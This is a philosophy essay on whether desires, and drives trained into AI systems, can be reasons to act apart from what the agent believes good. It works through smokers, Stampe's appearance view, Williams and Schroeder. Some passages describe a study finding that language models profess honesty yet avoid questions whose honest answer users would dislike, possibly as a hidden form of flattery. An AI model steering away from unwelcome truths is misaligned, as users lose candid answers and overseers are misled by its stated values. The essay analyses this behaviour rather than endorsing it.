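# Whether Desires and Trained Drives Can Be Reasons to Act, Whatever the Agent Believes Is Good

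## What the question asks

Philosophers of action have long disputed whether a desire can justify an action as well as explain it. In ordinary talk, people both explain and defend what they did by saying what they wanted. Drai (2013), in *The Normative Significance of Desires*, gives the example of taking an umbrella. Her desire not to get wet moves her to take it, and also seems to justify taking it. Many philosophers deny that wanting a thing gives anyone a reason to pursue it, and hold that any such reason comes from what is good about the thing.

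An agent who wants something without believing it good is a better test than the umbrella example. Someone who wants to stay dry usually also thinks it good to stay dry, so that example can't show whether the desire alone is a reason to act.

A smoker might want a cigarette while sincerely believing that nothing about it is good. She expects neither pleasure nor relief from it, but she lights it anyway. The example has to exclude both because a smoker who thinks the cigarette will taste nice does believe something good about it, even if she believes the harm is greater. Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, constructs a tidier case for the same purpose. Tom loves chocolate and sees a rather dry cake with a lavish chocolate coating. A scientist then alters him so that chocolate will hurt him and cancel any pleasure he might have taken in it. Tom learns of this and believes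 it. He now thinks the coating, which was all that had attracted him to the cake, counts against eating it, but he still feels inclined to eat when he looks at it.

Suppose a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, puts honesty first when a user asks it to rank its values. But when it has to choose which of two questions to answer, it tends to avoid the one whose honest answer the asker would not like. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found this tendency in *AI Revealed Preferences*, where they gave 20 models pairs of questions and required each model to answer the one it picked. Questions with a high chance of an unwelcome honest answer scored 310 points lower on the Elo scale, a rating system used in chess, than otherwise similar questions. With that gap, a model would pass over such a question about six times in seven. The honesty ranking is an assumption, since Wang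 and colleagues did not ask the models what they value most. They use "preference" only for a stable disposition to choose, and take no position on whether the models experience anything.

The smoker and the model look alike from the outside, since both act in ways that their own accounts of what is good don't support. Whether either has a reason for acting this way depends on which kind of reason we mean.

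### Kinds of reason

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. Philosophers call a reason pro tanto when it has some weight but other reasons can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke. The fact that the joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. If the embarrassment weighs more, one ought to keep quiet. The dispute over desire is about whether the smoker's wanting the cigarette gives her any reason to smoke it. Someone can hold that it does without holding that she ought to smoke.

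A motivating reason is the consideration for which an agent acts. It can also be a normative reason, one that favours the action, as when a Chancellor taxes sugar because the tax will reduce child obesity. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That consideration motivates her but does not favour the tax. A motivating reason can even be false. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful, but she has not. The fact that he *believes* her unfaithful explains the killing, and philosophers call such a fact an explanatory reason.

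On this usage, a motivating reason is something the agent has in view when he decides what to do. Othello's jealousy and his desire to kill move him, but they are not motivating reasons. Donald Davidson instead took the agent's reason to be a pair of mental states, a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Finlay, in *Motivation to the Means*, objects that this fails to distinguish the reasons why someone acted from the reasons why he should act. A desire for soda and a belief about vending machines explain why a man feeds coins into one, much as metal fatigue explains why a plane crashed, but neither explanation mentions anything that favoured what happened. Finlay argues that something moves a person as a reason only if it appears to him to favour the action at least a little. Darwall (2003), in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, thinks the dispute is partly verbal, but finds a real difference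 between having a goal and taking something as a reason.

The smoker certainly has a goal, but it is less clear whether she takes anything as a reason. Warren Quinn imagined a man who has a brute disposition to turn on radios but sees nothing good about doing so. He does not seem to act for a reason, and the same may be true of the smoker.

Rationalising an action is also different from justifying it. To rationalise an action, in the philosophers' sense, is to make it sensible from the agent's own point of view, not to invent an excuse for it afterwards. To justify it is to show that normative reasons support it. Shaw takes an example from Bernard Williams in which someone wants a beer and mistakes a glass of gasoline for one. Her desire and mistaken belief rationalise taking a sip but do not justify it. Gregory (2018), in *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?*, describes a man whose constant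 betting on horses looks irrational until he explains that he is running an experiment and wants to know how bookmakers treat regular customers. This desire makes sense of the bets, whether or not the experiment is worth the money.

### Three claims about independence

A value belief is a belief that something is good or that there is reason to do it. The thesis that desires can be reasons independently of value beliefs can mean three things. The motivational claim is that a desire can move an agent who has no value belief about its object. The rationalising claim is that such a desire can also make the action sensible from the agent's own point of view. The justifying claim is that it can give the agent a normative reason, if only a weak one.

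One can accept the motivational claim without accepting that desires make actions sensible or give normative reasons for them. Gregory points out that people have many dispositions whose exercise is neither rational nor irrational, such as squinting in bright light or tripping when distracted. If a desire were only another such disposition, it would move people without making their actions more sensible. The gasoline example shows that an action can be sensible from the agent's point of view even when the facts count against it. So a philosopher can consistently hold that the smoker's craving makes sense of her lighting up but gives her no normative reason to do it.

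Few of the positions depend on denying that a person can be moved to do something she sees no good in. Gregory comes closest to denying it, because he holds that a desire simply is a belief about reasons. Yet he does not deny that a heroin addict can be moved to inject while believing he has no reason to. According to Shaw, Gregory calls the addict's state a "primitive compulsion or drive" and therefore not a desire. Shaw suspects special pleading. Tom's inclination towards the cake resembles any other appetite, and its resistance to his judgement is a poor reason to deny that it is a desire.

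The serious disagreements are about the rationalising and justifying claims. Gregory argues that desires can rationalise actions only because they are like beliefs. Dennis Stampe held that wanting something consists in its seeming good to you, whatever you believe, and that this seeming can make an action rational, much as a wall's looking red makes it rational to believe that it is red. Shaw rejects the existing versions of both accounts for basic appetites such as hunger and thirst. He appeals instead to their biological function, which he thinks is part of what attunes people to their reasons.

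The main rival theories of justification are desire-based and value-based. Desire-based theories hold that an agent's normative reasons depend on what the agent wants, or would want if better informed, while value-based theories hold that they come from what is worthwhile about an action or its outcome. Suppose there will be dancing at a party and Ronnie wants to dance. A desire-based theorist says the dancing gives him a reason to go because he wants to dance. A value-based theorist says it does so only if his dancing would be worthwhile in some way. Some philosophers hold intermediate views. Darwall agrees that not all normative reasons rest on desires, but he thinks an adult whose parents press her to eat broccoli can treat the fact that she does not want it as a reason to refuse, out of respect for herself as an independent person.

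### Five theories of desire

Whether the smoker's case is possible depends partly on the definition of "desire." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) groups theories of desire by the feature each treats as essential. The smoker's desire for a cigarette can illustrate all of them.

| Theory | What it is to want a cigarette | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Action-based | To be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to result in smoking one | A nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will produce a double fault may become disposed to serve that way, without wanting to fault |
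| Pleasure-based | To be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that one is smoking, and displeasure when it seems that one is not | Pleasure may be an effect of getting what one wants, and so distinct from the wanting |
| Good-based | To believe that smoking it is good or, on Stampe's version, for smoking it to appear good | Rats want to get away from cats, yet they do not seem to represent anything as good |
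| Attention-based | To have one's attention drawn again and again to what seems to count in favour of smoking | Desire directs attention in other ways too, for instance towards any news of the thing one wants |
| Learning-based | To use the representation of smoking to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process that also produces new wants by association | A creature that could neither move nor feel might have desires |

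The action-based theory of desire has the most supporters. Other philosophers count a state as a desire when enough of the typical signs occur together, rather than defining desire by a single feature.

If desires are dispositions to act, to feel pleasure or to learn, the smoker can want the cigarette without believing anything good about it. If desires are beliefs about the good, this description of her is contradictory, and either she believes something good about the cigarette or she does not really want it. Stampe's version and the attention-based theory allow for her case only if the cigarette still strikes her favourably in some way that her considered opinion rejects.

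The choice of theory matters at least as much for the language model. An action-based theorist can say the model wants to avoid unwelcome answers as long as it has beliefs about what its choices will bring about, but a pleasure-based theorist must first find out whether it can feel anything.

### What a language model says about its values

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, a program feeds the model enormous quantities of text. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and at each point in the text it computes how probable every possible next word or word fragment is. The program then changes the numbers slightly to make the one that actually came next more probable. After a very large number of these changes, the model can continue almost any text in almost any voice. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant. They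 usually start by giving it sample conversations to imitate, then let it produce its own answers, which they score. The scores come from people who compare answers, from a second model that has learned to predict people's ratings, or from a program that checks whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. The training program adjusts the numbers again to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. This process is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward.

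When a language model says "I value honesty above everything", that sentence is also a product of its training. The pretraining text contains many people and fictional machines professing values, and raters may favour some self-descriptions over others during post-training. Both influences can make the sentence more probable without changing what the model does when honesty is awkward, because rewarding a statement about honesty is separate from rewarding an honest answer to a painful question. Training may shape both in the same direction, but the statement alone does not show that it has done so.

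The avoidance of unwelcome questions may have a similar origin. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings first produced models that flattered their users, and that the flattery has since become less visible, so that a model with the choice now says nothing about bad work instead of praising it. This is a conjecture, because they had no access to versions of the models from before post-training and could not test which stage produced which preference. A stable tendency of this sort is a trained drive, whichever stage produced it.

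An agent's stated value belief is what it says it believes about value, which can differ from what it actually believes. People, for example, can be insincere or deceive themselves. The smoker's case assumes that the smoker does neither, but researchers can't simply assume that an actual model is sincere. They have to infer any beliefs it has from what it says and chooses.

Both kinds of evidence also depend on how researchers collect them. In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers asked models to rate activities from 0 to 100, in one wording by how much the model would like the user to do the activity and in another by how much the model would enjoy it. These are different questions, because one can want someone else to do an activity without enjoying it oneself. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), researchers let models answer a moral dilemma with "equal" or "depends" instead of choosing one of the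 two actions, and excluded those answers when they ranked the models' preferences. Without these options, the test would have recorded a preference every time.

The model that ranks honesty first and avoids unwelcome questions therefore fits more than one description. It may believe that honesty is best but have a trained drive that leads it to choose otherwise, like the smoker. It may hold a different belief about value, which matches its choices better than its stated ranking does. Or it may have no beliefs about value, only one trained tendency in how it talks about honesty and another in which questions it picks. In that case the closer human comparison is Uma, a child in one of Shaw's examples, who wants the ice cream at a restaurant and is too young to think about what justifies choosing it. Shaw finds it natural to say that Uma's desire still makes her choice rational. If he is right,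 lacking beliefs about value would not by itself prevent a model's drive from rationalising what the model does, and the harder question would be whether the drive is a desire.

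## Stampe's view that wanting is a way of seeming good

In 1986, Dennis Stampe objected to action-based theories of desire with the example of a tennis player whose nerves dispose her to serve a double fault that she does not want, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A defender of those theories could reasonably answer that a desire must work through the player's choices and not through her nerves, but this raises the question of what a desire contributes to a choice that nerves do not. Stampe answers that when someone wants a thing, it seems good to her. The double fault does not seem good to the player in any way.

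### The argument in steps

Stampe gave this answer in *The Authority of Desire* (1987). Gregory (*Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?*) and McCormack (*Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, 2023) both count him among the sources of the argument that desires must present their objects favourably, since otherwise they could not make actions rational. The argument, combined with a contrast Stampe drew between wanting and believing, runs as follows.

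1. What a person wants affects what it makes sense for her to do.
2. A mere disposition to act would not have this effect. The tennis player's nerves do not make her serve any more sensible.
3. So a desire must present its object to her in a favourable light.
4. Believing a thing good is not the same as wanting it. She can believe it good though it does not seem so to her, but she cannot want it though it does not seem so.
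5. So to want a thing is for it to seem good to her, much as a wall may look red.
6. The way things look gives her some justification for taking them to be that way. She needs no further belief for this, unless she has grounds to distrust how they look.
7. In the same way, wanting a thing gives her some justification for pursuing it, whatever she believes about its value.

The contrast between wanting and believing shows at most that people want only what seems good to them, not that wanting something is the same as its seeming good. A swim might seem good to a depressed man looking at a lake, yet he might feel no wish to swim. Stampe's defender would have to reply that the man only believes the swim would be good, and it is hard to see how to settle that disagreement without already having a theory of desire.

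Stampe needs the sense of "seems" in which something can seem true to a person who is sure it is false. For example, 0.999…, with the nines repeating forever, seems smaller than 1 even to someone who has followed the proof that the two are equal. A detective who says, after reading the file, that the suspect seems innocent is instead using the word to report a cautious belief.

### Why a seeming might have authority

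Suppose a woman believes that a lake is good for swimming because a friend told her so. If he was guessing, she can't defend her trip by citing her belief, because a belief can only pass on support it has received from elsewhere. When she sees that a wall is red, by contrast, she does not rely on an earlier belief that it is red. Philosophers call this kind of support epistemically basic, meaning that it can support other justifications without depending on them. If wanting is a kind of seeming, desires could support beliefs about value as sight supports beliefs about color. Desires could therefore have an authority that a belief about value never has by itself.

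*Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good* (McCormack 2022) gives an example that fits this idea. Ruth is on a long flight with aching legs. She feels an intense desire to stretch them into the aisle, and does so without deliberating. If asked why, she might say that she just wanted to, and she would be baffled if then asked why wanting to justified it. Compare a man who sees his wife's car in the drive and concludes that she is at home. If asked why the car shows this, he would have to explain further, because she doesn't always drive to work. Ruth's answer, unlike his, seems to need no further justification. But her legs do ache, and almost anyone would count relief from an ache as good. A philosopher who thinks that only value gives reasons will say that the relief is what makes further justification unnecessary, and that the wanting merely draws her attention to it.

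The comparison with sight also limits the kind of authority a desire can have. A wall's looking red makes it rational to believe that it is red, but does not make it red. Likewise, a swim's seeming good would not make it good. On McCormack's account of views like Stampe's, normative reasons come from value, value does not depend on desire, and a desire can misrepresent it. The swim's seeming good could then rationalise the swim directly, but would help to justify it only by revealing a normative reason that already existed.

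Graham Oddie developed a version of the view in *Value, Reality, and Desire* (2005). He holds that desires are experiences of value and that they support beliefs about value without guaranteeing that those beliefs are true. According to McCormack, this support is probabilistic, meaning that a desire makes it more likely, but not certain, that there is a reason to pursue its object. Oddie also calls desires "theory-laden", which suggests that what a person already believes affects what seems good to her.

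### Desires that persist against belief

Recalcitrant desires, which persist even though the agent believes their object is not good, are the best evidence for the appearance view. A stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, McCormack points out that a man can want a third cup of coffee before noon while believing that he won't enjoy it and that it will make him sick. If his desire were a belief about value, it should give way to the evidence as other beliefs do. McCormack admits that beliefs can also persist despite contrary evidence, so the difference is one of degree. Still, people expect someone to drop a belief as soon as he sees that it is false, but they seldom expect cravings to disappear so quickly.

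The smoker is a harder case because she expects neither pleasure nor relief from the cigarette, so it is not obvious what could seem good about it. Saying that she must find it attractive, or she would not want it, is not enough. "She finds the cigarette attractive" could mean only that it attracts her, and then the appearance view would add nothing to the fact that she wants it. Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, gives the parallel example of a man who finds his dinner indigestible. He may simply have a cramp, without having any attitude to his dinner.

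A defender therefore has to point to something in her experience besides the pull. Perhaps she pictures the first draw and it strikes her as satisfying, although she knows it will not be. That is believable for cigarettes, but less so for McCormack's example, taken from Donald Davidson, of someone who wants to drink a can of paint and finds the desire baffling. The defender has to say either that drinking the paint seems good to this person in some way or that this person does not really want to drink it. Whether anyone strongly desires something that does not seem good to them in any way is partly a question for research on addiction.

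### Known illusions and unreliable desires

Gregory uses the comparison with illusions to argue against the appearance view. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length have arrowheads at their ends that make one line look longer. Suppose a woman knows about the illusion and has measured the lines, and someone offers her a bet on which is longer. How the lines look is irrelevant to whether she should take the bet. Gregory concludes that if a desire were only an appearance, it would be just as irrelevant once the agent had rejected it. He considers the reply that the look of the lines would at least make it intelligible for her to bet on the one that looks longer. He answers that a tired person might come to believe that the lines differ, but someone who believed them equal and bet otherwise would make no sense to us. And even if we could understand her bet, that would not make it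 rational, since we can understand many choices that come from bias.

The woman in this example, however, not only believes that the lines are equal but also knows that figures of this kind make equal lines look unequal. She could have the belief without the knowledge. If she had never heard of the illusion and had measured the lines only once, with a worn tape, she might still believe that they were equal. But their looking unequal should then make her less sure, and it might be sensible to measure again before betting.

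The following example, with numbers invented for this report, shows how the same distinction would apply to desire. Suppose a woman is considering 1,000 options, 400 of which are good. A good option has a 0.8 probability of seeming good to her, and any other option has a 0.4 probability. So about 320 of the good options and 240 of the others will seem good to her. If she wants a particular option and knows nothing else about it, the chance that it is good is 320 out of 560, or about 0.57, compared with 0.4 before she took account of her desire.

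| Chance that the option is good, before counting the desire | Chance of wanting it if it is good | Chance of wanting it if it is not | Chance that it is good, given that she wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

When she starts at 0.1, she thinks the option is very probably not good, and she still thinks so after her desire raises the figure to 0.18. The desire has still carried some weight against her value belief. If she would want the option just as much whether or not it was good, her desire carries no weight, and the figure stays at 0.4. On this evidential reading, a desire can keep some authority when the agent believes the option is not good, but not when she believes the desire is unreliable.

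On this reading, the smoker's craving doesn't count in favour of smoking if she knows that nicotine dependence would make her crave the cigarette whatever its merits. The same is true of Shaw's Tom, who is still inclined towards the cake after the scientist has made chocolate painful to him, because he knows that the sight of the coating would tempt him just as much whether or not chocolate hurt him. The man's desire for a third coffee does count a little, as long as his wants usually have some connection with what he will enjoy, because it is then a small sign that he has misjudged the coffee.

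### Whether seemings support actions or only beliefs

The evidential reading answers the illusion objection but leaves the appearance view open to another of Gregory's objections. In the calculation, the desire changes how likely the woman should think it is that the option is good, and it affects what she should do only by changing what she should believe. Gregory thinks this is backwards, because a desire's main rational effect is on action. If someone asks a person why she thinks a film is good, she can't properly answer that she wants to see it.

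The film example is not decisive, because her desire to see the film is at most a sign that seeing it would be good for her, not that the film itself is good. If someone asked why she expected to enjoy it, "I've been wanting to see it for weeks" would be a less strange answer. McCormack accepts that desires support judgements. Someone who wants a cup of coffee is normally entitled to judge that she has a reason to drink one, and can then drink it for that reason. Gregory could answer that most hungry people never make this extra judgement.

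Karl Schafer avoids the extra step by changing the comparison. When a woman sees that it is raining, her experience presents the rain as a fact, without including the thought that it is *true* that it is raining. In believing that it is raining, she accepts what her experience presents. Schafer argues that a desire to swim likewise presents swimming as something to do, and that in forming an intention to swim she accepts what the desire presents. The desire therefore supports the intention directly, with no belief about value in between. Sergio Tenenbaum similarly holds that to want something is to be inclined to hold it good, and to intend it is to hold it good outright. Shaw objects that neither explains what it is to present an action *as* something to do, or how this differs from presenting as true the claim that one ought to do it. Without such an explanation, they have described the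 power of desires to rationalise actions but not explained it.

### Archer's coin

In *Do Desires Provide Reasons?*, Archer attacks the same comparison by looking for something that could take a desire's place. He distinguishes a verdict that merely coincides with a claim from one that provides evidence for it. Suppose a man in a windowless room wonders whether it is rainy, overcast or sunny outside, and the counting rhyme "eeny, meeny, miny, moe" lands on "overcast". That verdict gives him no more reason than before to believe that it is overcast, but seeing clouds through a window would. So he would be less entitled to his belief if the rhyme replaced the sight of clouds.

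Archer argues that such a replacement is always possible for desires. A man sitting under a tree notices a small, half-broken branch about to fall within his reach. He has no reason to catch it and no reason not to. If he wants to catch it and forms the intention to do so, he is not irrational. He is also not irrational if he has no desire either way and forms the intention because a coin flip favours catching it. The coin gives him no reason to catch the branch, yet his intention is as permissible as one based on a desire. Archer concludes that desires do not provide reasons in the way that perceptions do, though he does not deny that a desired object may seem good.

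Archer uses an example about perception to answer the objection that the coin works only because the man already wants to do one thing or the other. A man looking through a thin curtain can tell that it is raining, snowing or sleeting, but not which. If he picks one with a counting rhyme and it lands on snow, he is still not entitled to believe that it is snowing, because that doesn't follow from its being one of the three. Likewise, if desires supported intentions as perceptions support beliefs, a desire to do one thing or another could not support doing either in particular.

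Gregory answers this argument with the example of a cook who has a reason to make either lasagne or stroganoff, and who can act on that reason by making lasagne. Gregory is defending the view that desires are beliefs, but Stampe's followers can use the same answer. If it seems good to the cook to make one or the other, then making lasagne is a way of doing what seems good. Aims do differ from perceptions, because an aim supports anything that would achieve it while a perception supports only what follows from it, but this difference does not deprive desires of authority.

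Another weakness of the branch example is that the man has nothing to gain or lose, so almost any way of deciding is permissible, and a reason with a little weight would make no visible difference. The test would be fairer if catching the branch meant muddying his sleeve. A strong wish to catch it might still make doing so sensible, but a coin toss would not. Archer could answer that the pleasure of catching it makes up for the mud. To rule out that answer, the example would need a desire that the man does not expect to enjoy satisfying, and people's intuitions about such desires are much less firm.

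### Irrational desires

Gregory also argues that the appearance view cannot explain why some desires are irrational. Suppose a woman would rather go to a conference by train than by plane, because the train is better for the environment. She would rather fly than stay at home, because the conference is worth a short journey. But she would rather stay at home than take the train, because the conference is not worth a long one. She seems irrational because her preferences are circular. Yet if line A looked longer than line B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, the viewer would not be irrational. Gregory adds that someone who wants an end and knows the means to it ought to want the means, but nobody is ever rationally required to have a new appearance.

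McCormack replies that philosophers who treat desires as beliefs also find the irrationality in a set of mental states or a piece of reasoning, not in a desire by itself. An appearance theorist can similarly say that a desire is irrational if any belief based on it would make the agent's mental states incoherent. This seems right in the conference case. If the woman noticed the circle and declined to trust any of the three appearances, she would be in a puzzling position, but it is not clear that she would be irrational.

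The reply doesn't help with the means to an end, where the fault is that the agent lacks a desire. Here an appearance theorist can use Archer's point that an intention commits the agent to acting and a desire does not. A man may want to eat cake and also want not to, without being irrational, but he can't rationally intend both. On that view, a climber who intends to reach a summit and knows she needs a rope is irrational if she doesn't intend to bring one, whether or not she also wants the rope.

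Desires also respond to reasoning, which perceptions seldom do. A woman who wonders whether she wants to visit Tonga this summer can look into the matter and make up her mind, but thinking won't change what colour a wall looks to her. Gregory admits that beliefs may sometimes affect how things look. Telling someone that there are snakes about may make nearby vines look more like snakes. But telling them that there are *no* snakes about might do the same, so this is not a rational process.

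McCormack describes how information could rationally change the way things appear. In one example, Giulia walks through a eucalyptus forest where the young trees have round leaves and the mature ones have long, tapering leaves. She doesn't know this, so she sees two kinds of tree. After her friend Valentina explains, she sees the round-leaved trees as young versions of the others. McCormack thinks desires depend on background information in the same way. A man imagines a coffee and it seems good to him, but then he remembers that he has just brushed his teeth and imagines the taste of coffee mixed with mint. The coffee stops seeming good, without his having to infer anything from a belief about its value.

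This works well for the desire for coffee, but it is less convincing for the desire to buy a train ticket, which most people have only because they want to get somewhere. The ticket itself need not seem good to them. An appearance theorist could apply the view only to things people want for their own sake, and say that the desire for the ticket gets its authority from the desire for the journey. Gregory objects that this splits the theory of desire in two, and that a desire for money rationalises earning it as much as a desire for cake rationalises eating it. The split seems acceptable, because someone who stopped wanting to make the journey would normally lose her reason to buy the ticket as well.

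### Children, animals and the aim of desire

Young children want things long before they have any idea of what is worth wanting. Velleman argues that adults teach them this idea by correcting desires they already have. If wanting a biscuit meant representing it as good, neither a dog nor a child who lacked the concept of goodness could want one.

Jennifer Hawkins replies that infants and animals may have proto-concepts, cruder forms of adult concepts. Archer rejects the conclusion that desires provide reasons, but he suggests a different defence. A theory of how desires justify actions need only cover agents who can have justifications. An adult who hears a siren may be justified in believing that a fire engine is near, while a baby who hears it is not, and nobody takes this as an objection to theories of hearing. But Archer's defence treats Uma, the child who wants ice cream, differently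 from an adult with the same desire. If Uma's choice makes sense because she wants the ice cream, as Shaw thinks, then a choice can make sense without an adult's more advanced concepts.

Schafer and Tenenbaum don't have this problem to the same degree, because they place the favourable element in how a desire presents its object, not in a thought about goodness. Velleman finds a deeper fault in a view of this kind. Someone who believes that it is raining regards it as true that it is raining, but a daydreamer also, in a sense, regards her daydream as true. A belief can support other beliefs because it also aims at the truth, so that evidence controls what people believe, whereas a daydream has no such aim and so justifies nothing.

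Velleman argues that desire is like the daydream in this respect. Wanting something means regarding it as something to bring about, but nothing makes desire track what is really worth bringing about. As far as he can see, desire aims only at what is attainable. People can wish for something they think impossible, or hope for something that has already happened, but strictly speaking they cannot want either. He concludes that, from a person's own point of view, a desire gives her no more justification than a fantasy would. He allows that the fact that she has the desire may be a reason for her to act. But that fact could justify her action even if she were unaware of it, so it could not be what guided her.

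This is the most serious objection to Stampe's argument, because it challenges the part of the comparison with perception that the argument depends on. An experience of red supports the belief that something is red partly because people normally see colours accurately. Stampe's defenders therefore have to show that something keeps a person's desires in line with what is good, even if the person does not.

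### Shaw's appeal to biological function

Shaw offers such an account for basic desires, such as hunger, thirst and cravings that arise without deliberation. He credits Stampe with the idea of looking at the mechanisms that produce desires. Shaw takes a mechanism's biological function to be whatever its ancestors did that explains why it exists now. The mechanisms behind basic desires exist because they moved earlier organisms to eat, drink, flee and mate. Their function is to regulate motivation so that it serves these ends in conditions like those in which the mechanisms evolved. Shaw argues that just as vision has the function of representing the world accurately, the system that produces desires has the function of getting organisms to pursue what is good for them.

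The system does this by producing lasting desires, such as a sweet tooth, which give rise to passing ones. Suppose someone sees ripe strawberries and wants to eat them. Her attention keeps returning to their red flesh or to remembered flavours, and she feels an impulse to give these features weight when she decides what to do. Shaw calls this being attuned to a reason. Her apparent reason for eating the strawberries is that they are ripe and red. She does not need the further thought that this is a reason, so a small child can have the same apparent reason, which answers the objection from children. Shaw also found that Schafer and Tenenbaum gave no content to the idea that a desire presents its object as good. On this account, the desire does so by coming from a system that has the function of finding what is good.

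Velleman complained that nothing makes desire track value, and Shaw replies, in effect, that natural selection does. The reply depends on Shaw's explicit assumption that people have prudential reasons to eat, drink and do the other things survival depends on. This assumption is modest for hunger and thirst. But reproductive success is a less reliable guide to what is good for a person, and Shaw also counts as basic the desires for money, drugs and a trip to Mars, which are learned and only indirectly connected with survival. Modern conditions can weaken that connection further, as when a taste for sugar that once helped people find ripe fruit leads them to a vending machine.

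Shaw holds that acting on a basic desire is rational only if the person remains suitably sensitive to whatever would weaken her reasons, just as sight supports a judgement of colour only if the viewer would allow for strange lighting. Tom's inclination shows that a desire can persist without a value belief, but he knows what chocolate will now do to him, so the inclination probably would not make eating the cake rational on Shaw's conditions. The smoker is in much the same position. Shaw also leaves open whether normative reasons depend on desires, so his account bears mainly on the rationalising claim.

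### Whether Stampe accepts the evidential reading

Shaw's account and the comparison with perception both suggest that Stampe treats a desire as evidence, but this reading makes it hard to explain why desires have an authority of their own. If a desire's authority comes from the mechanism behind it, that authority should depend on how well the mechanism tracks the good, which is what the invented probabilities measure. A friend's recommendation can also raise the probability that a swim would be good, perhaps by more than a desire does. If a desire did no more than that, it would have no authority that a well-supported belief lacked. Stranger still, the last row of the table implies that a woman who usually wanted what was bad for her could treat wanting something as a reason to avoid it rather than pursue it.

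Philosophers who cite Stampe do not settle the matter. McCormack lists Oddie, but not Stampe, among those who hold that desires give inconclusive support. McCormack instead cites Stampe among those who think that wanting something can end a demand for reasons, as seeing something can. That suggests a different reading, on which a person who wants a thing is entitled to pursue it by default. She does not have to work out how reliable her desires are, any more than she has to check her eyesight before believing that a wall is red. This reading fits the title of Stampe's paper better than the evidential reading does, though the evidential reading fits Oddie better.

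The two readings differ over someone who has never thought about whether her desires are reliable. On one, she may act on them by default, but on the evidential reading their weight depends on how reliable they actually are. The readings agree about the smoker if she knows her craving would come whether or not the cigarette was good. That knowledge takes away the craving's authority, which her belief that there is nothing good about smoking would not do by itself.

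## Desires as reasons in their own right

Stampe thinks a desire has authority because it is a way for something to seem good. Other philosophers think a desire can give a reason even when nothing seems good about its object. If they are right, the smoker may have a reason to smoke even though she knows that her craving is no guide to whether the cigarette is worth having. These philosophers disagree about how a desire could give such a reason and how strong the reason would be.

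### Williams's bottle of petrol

Bernard Williams (1981), in *Internal and External Reasons*, distinguishes two readings of the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the claim is true only if the action would serve some motive the person has. On the external reading, it can be true whatever her motives are. Williams finds it very plausible that all external claims are false.

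Williams tests the internal reading on the example that Shaw's gasoline case is based on, in which a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams concludes that the man has no reason to drink the petrol, though drinking it would be rational given his false belief. In general, a desire gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong to think that the action will satisfy it.

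Williams makes no such correction for desires whose objects are worthless. He says regrettable, imprudent or deviant motives raise different issues, but he does not exclude them. So if the smoker knows the facts about cigarettes, her craving can still give her a reason under his rule. A desire that depended on a false belief about value might fail his test, but her craving doesn't depend on any belief about value.

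Deliberation could still get rid of the craving. For Williams, deliberating includes imagining what an outcome would be like, and people sometimes stop wanting a thing once they do this. If the smoker vividly imagines the stale taste and still wants the cigarette, her craving has survived at least that part of deliberation. Deliberation also draws on all of a person's motives, which for Williams include loyalties, projects, emotional patterns and dispositions to evaluate things, as well as ordinary desires.

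Williams's main argument, however, starts from the claim that a reason must be able to explain what someone does. In a Henry James story, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no reasoning from his present motives would lead him to enlist. Williams argues that only something that motivates Owen could explain his joining. Owen might come to *believe* that family honour is a reason, and that belief could move him. But for the family to be right, he would have to reach the new motive by deliberating correctly, and he has no motive from which that deliberation could start.

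If this argument succeeds, every reason to act requires a motive. But a philosopher could accept the argument and still hold that a motive provides a reason only when its object is worth pursuing. To show that the smoker's craving is enough to provide a reason, someone has to explain how a desire makes a fact a reason.

### Ronnie, Bradley and Schroeder's definition

Mark Schroeder explains reasons by people's desires in his book *Slaves of the Passions*. In his example, Ronnie likes dancing and Bradley can't stand it, so the fact that there will be dancing at a party gives Ronnie a reason to go and Bradley a reason to stay away. What they like explains the difference. Schroeder's Humean theory, named after David Hume, is that every reason has the same kind of explanation as Ronnie's. He defends part of the theory in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons* (2007) and summarises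 the whole in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions* (2010).

By his definition, a fact R is a reason for a person to do A if she desires some outcome p and R helps explain why her doing A would promote p. For example, suppose Susan wants coffee and there is some in the lounge. The fact that there is coffee in the lounge helps explain why going there would get her some, so it is a reason for her to go. She also wants to talk philosophy, and philosophers gather where there is coffee, so that desire makes the same fact a reason for her to go as well.

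On this account, Susan's reason to go to the lounge is that there is coffee there, and her desire is a background condition that makes this fact a reason. A person must meet certain conditions to be president of the United States, but those conditions are not part of the president. So Susan can think about where the coffee is without thinking about herself. For the smoker, the fact that there are cigarettes in the drawer is a reason to open it. The definition doesn't mention the smoker's beliefs about the value of smoking or how smoking seems to her.

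An action promotes an outcome if it makes that outcome more likely than it already is. Schroeder imagines a driver who wants to be home by six. One route will get him there in time, another has a one per cent chance of doing so, and a third has no chance. He should probably take the first, but he also has some reason to take the second, because it gives him a better chance than the third. Schroeder hopes that this undemanding standard can also explain moral reasons. If torturing children is wrong, then even Liz, who cares nothing about morality or other people's pain, has a reason not to do it. Refraining from torturing children may promote almost any desire a person could have, at least a little. Schroeder admits that showing this would take a great deal of work.

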